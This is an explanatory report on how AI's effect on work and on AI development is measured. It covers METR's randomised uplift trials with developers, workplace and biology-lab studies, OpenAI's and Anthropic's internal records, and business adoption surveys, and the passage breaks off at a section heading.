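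When a person solves a famous problem, they usually have to find an idea that others can learn and use elsewhere, so the solution is good evidence of new understanding. But Lean can verify that a proof is correct even if no one can follow it. Bloom's standard is that a solution would merit a good paper if a person had produced it. This standard is therefore a better guide to how difficult a problem is than to how much mathematicians would learn from a machine's proof.

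The objection means that a count of solved problems can approach 100% while the headroom in understanding remains large. Measuring that headroom would require checking whether mathematicians can explain the proofs and use the ideas in them. The results are no less impressive as a measure of problem-solving, and there is some evidence that AI is useful to mathematicians. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

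### How wording sets the date of a forecast

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend on the same choices. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the trend on its scale and expects models to reach its top-performer level by October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

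Both forecasts use highly skilled people as the reference, but they are about 20 years apart. The Policy Lab's top-performer level is based on very little data, with only two scores at that level in its list of technical baselines. One is from a top player on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken, and the other is from a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ho and colleagues' slower trend would reach 4.53 only around the start of 2029, although the two scales differ slightly.

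The institute's milestone is much more demanding, mainly because of the word "every". Suppose AI passed the bar in most occupations by 2030 but took until 2050 to pass it in the last one. Forecasts for "most occupations" and "every occupation" would then differ by 20 years, even if the forecasters agreed about the pace of progress. A single profession that depends on personal trust or long experience could determine when the milestone is reached.

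The assumption that the milestone arrives this century makes the dates earlier. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that it comes after 2100 or never would give a later median without that assumption. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and might give different dates now. But even a panel that expected very fast progress could reasonably give a later date for the occupation where AI is weakest, out of several hundred, than for a score on technical exams.

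## Experiments that time people working with and without AI

Most benchmarks test AI working alone, but people at work mostly use it as a tool. Researchers use the term **uplift** for the change in a person's speed or output when AI help is available. To measure it, they need to know how long the same person would have taken without AI. They can't find out by having the person repeat the task, because the first attempt would affect the second.

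If a programmer uses AI for routine bugs and fixes the hard ones by hand, the AI-assisted bugs will take less time even if the AI contributes nothing. Randomised trials avoid this problem by letting chance decide which people or tasks get the AI. Both groups of bugs then contain about the same mix of easy and hard ones, and any remaining difference in time comes from the AI or from luck. The measured time also includes writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and repairing it, none of which affects a benchmark score.

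### METR's first trial with developers

The first trials used artificial tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 56% less time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues objected that this exercise is unlike most programming and that the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Studies of real work had found increases of 14% to 51% in output, using measures such as lines of code, but AI can raise these measures just by writing wordier code.

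Becker and colleagues at METR timed 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025 on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own working time, including time spent on revisions after another developer had reviewed the code.

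The effect is the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, which averaged two hours, developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it would have given 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

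Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing or showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that the AI was least useful when the developer already had the context.

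Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this, since AI could still help a great deal with small new projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a LessWrong post, uses statistics to argue that if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, the result is compatible with large speed-ups and large slowdowns elsewhere. It estimates a 66% to 79% chance of a slowdown.

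### Felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

For example, a task that needs 60 minutes without AI took the developers about 71 minutes with it. A developer who believed AI had saved 20% would have thought the task needed 89 minutes without AI, about 29 minutes too many.

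The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for AI-assisted tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

In a larger survey between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with it. Seven respondents gave the highest estimates of the value AI added, at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated that value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about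 the earlier trial.

The survey doesn't show that typical users are wrong by as much as the developers were in 2025, because the tools had improved and nobody timed the respondents. It also used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. But in the one study that measured both perceived and actual speed in the same people, they felt faster with AI even though it slowed them down. That is a good reason not to treat any self-reported multiple as a measurement, including those that AI companies collect from their staff.

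### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported results in February 2026, using data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
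| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that AI saved time. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speed-up. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

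In an extreme case, a developer might have eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 5% of the time on the short tasks and cuts each long task to two hours. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submitted only the eight short tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by turning the study down. Among the tasks that remained, some developers were less likely to finish those for which the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

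These problems make the trial a poor guide to the size of the effect. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, raises the overall speed-up from 6% to 20% by adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose high values and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The selection problem will get worse as AI improves, since the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

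### Claude Fable 5 against Claude Opus 4.6

METR's latest design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task with a randomly assigned model, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training, run as fast as possible.

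In a METR pilot using a single optimisation task, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI. METR counted only the time people spent actively working, so the speedup in total elapsed time may differ. It published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research, and one optimisation task can't represent research in general.

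The more basic limitation is that the result includes no comparison with people working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 makes them only 1.5 times as fast. The pilot's result is consistent with both cases. It can show that a new model is an improvement, but an employer deciding whether to pay for AI at all needs the comparison with working without it.

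The 1.8 figure also doesn't measure how much better the final result was. The easiest improvements to a program usually come first, so people who reach the older model's result in 4.4 hours may gain little from the remaining 3.6 hours.

The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a way to recover the no-AI baseline. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes a person without AI, then time someone doing it with the latest AI. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would take 80 hours without AI. With 50 tasks that average an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost about $10,000. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the result would depend on the estimates. If the interpreter takes 40 hours by hand, the calculated speed-up is twice the true one.

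### Support agents, novices in a laboratory and office workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. The agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. Because the company gave agents access at different times, the researchers could compare those who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. This method is weaker than random assignment, since managers may have had reasons for the order, but the study covers far more people than METR's trials and observes them in their ordinary jobs.

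Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved most in both speed and quality, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could give new agents knowledge that the best ones already had.

Becker and colleagues note that other studies also tend to find larger gains among less experienced workers. This pattern may not hold for AI that does the work itself. *Who the Agent Rewards*, an explainer on this research, contrasts the studies of AI that gives recommendations with newer work on coding agents, where expertise is still an advantage. Someone has to give an agent a sensible assignment and notice when the result is wrong, and experts are better at both.

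The most demanding recent trial outside software took place in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with language models as well. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI completed a sequence of practical tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference of about one person.

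So few people finished that this measure was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given these results, a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but a modest one is plausible.

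Ordinary office work has had less rigorous testing. *AI and the future of work* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot aimed at a representative sample of British workers. Downes (2026), apparently summarising the same pilot, reports that AI improved quality in two types of task, monitoring processes and drafting technical specifications. It made people faster at interpreting information for others but did not observably improve how they organised and planned work. Because the effects varied so much between these four types of task, applying one average effect to a whole occupation could mislead.

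### Compared with the benchmark scores

None of these effects could have been read off a benchmark.

| Study | How AI did on its own | What changed when people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Support agents | The best model of 2020 scored 43.9% on MMLU | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| METR's first trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Novices in biology | Models scored highly on biology benchmarks | No clear change in how many finished |
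| METR's pilot | Fable 5 automated 15.8% of freelance projects and Opus 4.6 4.2% | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 |

The support company introduced its assistant mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, when the best language model got most MMLU questions wrong. A general exam like MMLU was a poor guide to the assistant's usefulness because customers' problems recur and the human agent could discard a bad suggestion before the customer saw it.

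The time horizon predicts the results for the developers in METR's study better than it might seem. With the typical slope of METR's original curves, a 50-minute horizon implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed on about 32% of two-hour tasks. At that rate, trying the AI first saves time only if prompting and checking take less than a third of the time the developer would need alone.

Those two hours were also the time taken by people who knew the code, unlike METR's contractors, as Joel Becker points out in a talk summarised by AI Engineer. If a contractor would have needed five hours for the same task, the curve implies a success rate of about 18%. A slowdown is much less surprising at that rate, particularly on projects with strict standards for documentation and testing.

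Scores on software benchmarks were more favorable to AI. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. In a trial of real work, the time needed to bring such code up to standard is included in the time taken with AI.

The biology benchmarks tested knowledge, whereas the novices also had to carry out procedures by hand and notice when something had gone wrong. The fourfold difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on freelance projects is in how often each model finishes alone, and it partly reflects better software. In METR's pilot, a person could take over wherever the older model failed, which would narrow the gap between the two models.

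### Why a faster task need not mean a faster project

People change what they work on when some tasks become cheap. METR distinguishes the tasks someone would do in a typical day without AI ("old tasks") from those they do once they have it ("new tasks"), and argues that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose an analyst spends seven hours a day on interviews, which AI doesn't speed up, and one hour on charts, which it makes ten times faster. The same work now takes 7.1 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.13. Because charts now take less time, the analyst starts spending two hours a day on them and six on interviews. The new day's work would take 26 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.25. The value of the analyst's daily work is now at least 1.13 times what it was, or the analyst would have had no reason to change the day. It is less than 3.25 times what it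 was, because most of the extra charts weren't worth making when each one took ten times as long.

The 2026 survey fits this pattern. Respondents reported working three times as fast, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. All these figures are self-reported, and even the lower ones may be too high.

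Projects also include waiting. In March 2026, METR's researchers spent two hours acting out a working day with imaginary AI that had a time horizon of about 200 hours. METR describes projects as nested loops, in which an agent writes code in minutes, a short experiment takes hours, and peer review, collecting data from people and training a model take days or weeks.

When the programming takes a week, a colleague can comment on the plan in the meantime without delaying anything. If an agent finishes the programming in an hour, the whole team has to wait for the comments, and a faster agent would hardly change the finishing date. METR expects experiments, data from people and feedback from managers or outside advisers to take up most of the time in such projects. A trial that times one person on one two-hour task does not measure that waiting.

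## Records of AI use inside AI companies

AI companies keep records of both tasks and projects, so they can see how often agents finish the work staff give them and how quickly the resulting models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires direct evidence from inside the companies, because public benchmarks can't show it. These companies are also a favourable case for AI, because many of their staff are skilled programmers with early access to the newest models.

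### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's figures come from requests that its researchers made to coding agents during their ordinary work. An AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, but nobody timed people on the same tasks. Its first release, in September 2026, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the agents look better if most of those were failures.

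The September data counted a task as a success even if a researcher had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. The November update reports the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that this share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

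OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, so this is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks.

Success also depends on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

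| Type of work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Inside OpenAI, agents did better at monitoring, explaining and analysing than at building, even though they are known for programming. Some types of work come in shorter tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

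This spread makes the overall trend harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose researchers ask for monitoring 20% of the time and serving code 80%. At the rates above, agents succeed on 36% of requests. If the researchers learn what agents are good at and split their requests evenly, the success rate rises to 52% with no change in the agents. Changes in delegation can also lower the success rate, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

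Staff find the agents valuable even at these success rates. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These trades were hypothetical, but staff behaviour also suggests that the agents are useful. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments.

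The use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. According to the iXBT article, agents' daily working time per researcher rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. People still supplied most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

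Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, it shows agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving at the same rate as OpenAI's.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about success rates on tasks of a known length. gentic.news reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, but this can't be compared with OpenAI's rates without knowing how long the tasks were. Anthropic's other figures range from a quarter of the work to a 45-fold increase.

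| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude, September 2026 | Over 90% of contributions | Who wrote the code |
| Daily code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | How much code there is |
| Research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Who takes the lead, under human supervision |
| Informal staff estimates, October 2026 | Up to 12 times as fast | How much faster people think they work |
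| Growth in capabilities since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | How quickly models' benchmark scores rise |

The first two figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, and they partly measure the same change. If engineers wrote as much code by hand as in 2024 and Claude wrote 97.8% of the total, there would be 45 times as much code as in 2024. Neither figure shows whether the additional code was worth writing.

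Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021 to 2024. It cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, according to The Decoder. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues dispute.

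A reader's comment on Kwa's note helps to show why the assumption about quality matters so much. Suppose programming used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if writing code became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as many results, and so only twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase in code means that the assumption of fixed amounts is wrong, that much of the code is longer or less valuable than before, or both. The jump from eight to 45 times within about a quarter makes it even less likely that the amount of code tracks the amount of research.

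Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses a critic's list that includes this figure. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models, which put the share at under 1% in February. The share of tasks Claude leads can be much lower than its share of the code because a person may choose the question, plan the experiment and interpret the result while Claude writes nearly every line.

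The largest estimates of how much AI speeds up individual work come from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff had been about four times with Claude Mythos Preview.

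METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a speedup for individuals doesn't imply an equal speedup for the company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the respondents' poor calibration. METR's own trial, in which developers felt faster while AI slowed them down, is another reason for doubt. Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals could coexist with a twofold gain for the company, because all the experiments would have to share the available chips and the extra ones would probably be less promising than those people would have run anyway.

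### METR's review of Anthropic

The 1.9 figure comes from METR, an outside organization whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to extracts published by Zvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and past gains in efficiency, and conducted about 15 interviews.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

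METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for doubts about the index. Most of the tests behind the index have answers that are easy to check, so the speed-up may be smaller on open-ended work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up if automation of research is now increasing it further.

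According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. AI's contribution would be about 0.24 if the new pace were 1.3, and 1.6 if it were 3. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading less than 1% of the company's research and development as late as February, although AI can speed up work without leading it.

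Readers can't check much of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

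METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration then under way. The review is therefore better evidence than the staff polls, but it relies unusually heavily on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of what it saw has several plausible interpretations.

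### Better tools or more money?

Anthropic was also spending much more. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing used to train models. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that laboratories also use computing to run agents that write software, design experiments and analyse results, and that every leading laboratory has enormously increased this use since METR's baseline period. METR's claim about training and Imas and Garicano's claim about inputs as a whole can therefore both be right.

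The two explanations also overlap, because a company pays for the AI that helps its researchers. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a month on research staff, adds $10 million a month of AI agents, and makes progress twice as fast. An economist comparing inputs with results would find that spending and progress had both doubled, and would conclude that efficiency had not improved. An evaluator who asks what would have happened without the agents would attribute the whole speed-up to AI. The difference matters for forecasts because, if each further increase in speed requires a similar increase in spending, the acceleration can continue only while spending keeps rising. If the agents also increase the progress made per dollar, the acceleration could last longer.

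In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the capabilities index, so part of an earlier jump could also have come from catching up. Todd also suggested that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusual amount, but METR's finding is evidence against that explaining the whole year.

On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the leading models the company tracks have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since the end of 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the versions of the index differ, so it doesn't measure OpenAI's own acceleration. The average would also hide a recent change, because the agents' total working time at OpenAI stayed below that of its human researchers until June 2026. But the comparison gives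 no sign that heavy use of agents has doubled the pace of progress at every leading company.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark time horizons

Naam uses the task-level records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. Naam estimates METR's 80% time horizon for the newest models using the rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the capabilities index. This gives almost nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. Naam puts the 80% horizon inside the companies at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, so the benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

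Both predictions are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon that Naam takes from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure in place of the predictions, the gap is 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. The gap would probably be wider if METR could measure the newer models, so the extrapolation doesn't create the discrepancy.

The 16-minute figure can be checked by fitting OpenAI's published rates with the same kind of curve METR uses, taking 2.8 hours as the typical length of the shorter group of tasks and 5.7 hours as that of the longer group.

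| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result agrees with Naam's partly by luck, because Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and the October figure doesn't. The October estimate also comes from a line through only two points, so small changes in the data can move it a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. The true horizon could easily be double the 16-minute estimate, but an error of that size can't explain a 33-fold gap.

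### Explaining the gap

Much of the gap between the horizons may come from a difference in tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program, while OpenAI's are those its researchers needed done in their daily work. This difference still supports Naam's practical point, because METR's chart is not a reliable guide to what an agent will finish at work.

Staff also know more than METR's contractors did. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in a field may need as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. If so, a task that METR counts as nine hours might take an OpenAI researcher under an hour, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. This correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the project, but OpenAI describes them only as the time a human would take.

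The estimated durations could be wrong in other ways. An estimate based on a request may miss the hours a person would have spent on a hidden fault, so agents may be completing longer tasks than the recorded estimates indicate. If the estimates were consistently half the true times, the estimated horizon would also be half its true length. But the estimates would have to be too short by a factor of 33 to explain the whole gap, which is hard to believe.

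Ambiguous requests affect the results more than one might expect, because an 80% success rate leaves little room for failures that aren't the agent's fault. Suppose a fifth of the requests at OpenAI were impossible to complete as written or failed because a tool was broken. Judging the agents only on the rest would raise their 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to 44. The benchmark-based estimate would then be 12 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the share is that high, and Naam maintains that the overall conclusions hold despite this kind of uncertainty.

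Several of these causes could combine. If a fifth of requests were impossible and researchers worked three times as fast as METR's contractors, about a fourfold gap would remain. If researchers instead worked ten times as fast, the gap would nearly disappear. The 33-fold figure is therefore good evidence that an hour on METR's chart does not equal an hour of work at OpenAI, but weak evidence that METR mismeasured what its chart describes.

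Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which matters more for forecasts. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) had suggested instead that messy work may shorten the tasks AI can handle by a constant factor, without changing how fast their length grows. A constant 33-fold gap would put work at OpenAI about five doublings behind the benchmark, or 22 months at the 131-day doubling time METR estimated in early 2026.

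OpenAI's success rates support more than one interpretation. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says. But if a fifth of requests were impossible throughout, the 80% horizon on the remaining requests would have grown from 19 minutes to 44, doubling about every six months. A constant share of impossible requests can therefore hide most of the improvement at high success rates.

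OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by having its researchers complete a random sample of the requests they had given to agents, this time without AI. The researchers' times would replace the estimates, and their failures would show how many of the requests nobody could have completed without it.

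## Surveys of firms and official statistics

Few companies outside the AI industry keep records as detailed as OpenAI's, so economists study what AI changes in ordinary firms by surveying the people who run them, reading company accounts, or analyzing payroll and tax records.

| Instrument | Who provides what | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Government business survey | Businesses of every size report whether they used AI recently | How much they used it and whether it helped |
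| Executive survey | Senior managers estimate how AI changed sales, staffing or profit | What would have happened without AI |
| Company accounts | Companies publish their revenue, costs and headcount | Which part of a change came from AI |
| Payroll and tax records | Employers record jobs, pay and sometimes hours | What workers produced, or whether they used AI, unless researchers add a survey |

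The main government source on AI use by American firms is a Census Bureau survey. The bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses each fortnight, and about 20,000 reply, according to a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write one advertisement and an insurer that handles most of its claims with AI would both answer yes.

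### A quarter of businesses and half of employees

In December 2026, Goldman Sachs put the share of US businesses using AI at 25%, based on the Census survey (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). But in a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

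Both can be true partly because most firms are small but most employees work for larger ones. In Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide 27% of jobs, while firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. If a town has 99 shops with two employees each and a factory with 302, and the only people who use AI at work are half the factory's staff, then 1% of the town's firms and 30% of its employees use AI.

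Large firms are more likely to use AI. In early 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with between 17% and 20% of firms overall, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Firm size can't explain the whole gap between surveys of firms and surveys of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The 32% counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including employees who don't use it themselves, so the share of employees who use AI should be lower. But that share was 50% in Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* Taken at face value, these figures imply that at least 18% of employees were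 using AI at work for employers who said they didn't use it.

The surveys must therefore define "use" differently. Gallup counts people who use AI a few times a year, while the Census question covers two weeks. Someone who uses AI once every three months has about a 15% chance of using it in a given two-week period. In the same Gallup survey, 28% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, which is compatible with the Census figure of 32%.

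Managers may also not know what their staff do, or may not think it worth reporting. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a Danish survey of workers. Among those whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided a chatbot, about 40% had used one at work and about 7% used one daily.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. When the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rate rose because the old question had missed uses such as marketing and administration. The European Union's survey is more detailed, asking about each of eight kinds of AI technology. About five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. If the same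 ratio held for American firms, about 34% of them would have been using AI in early 2025, twice the share measured months later with the new Census question.

Executives give much higher figures. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in November 2025 implied that 78% of the American workforce worked at firms that used AI. Weighting the Census results by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the questions and from who answers them. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list that includes robotics and image processing, and only 54% of the workforce was at firms that used language models. Allen instead attributes the difference mainly to the kinds of firms the surveys sample and how they count them.

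The Census figure is the best guide to how many businesses use AI enough for someone to report it. Gallup's figure for daily use better shows how far AI has become part of ordinary work, and it is less than a third of the 53% in the headline.

### What executives think AI has changed

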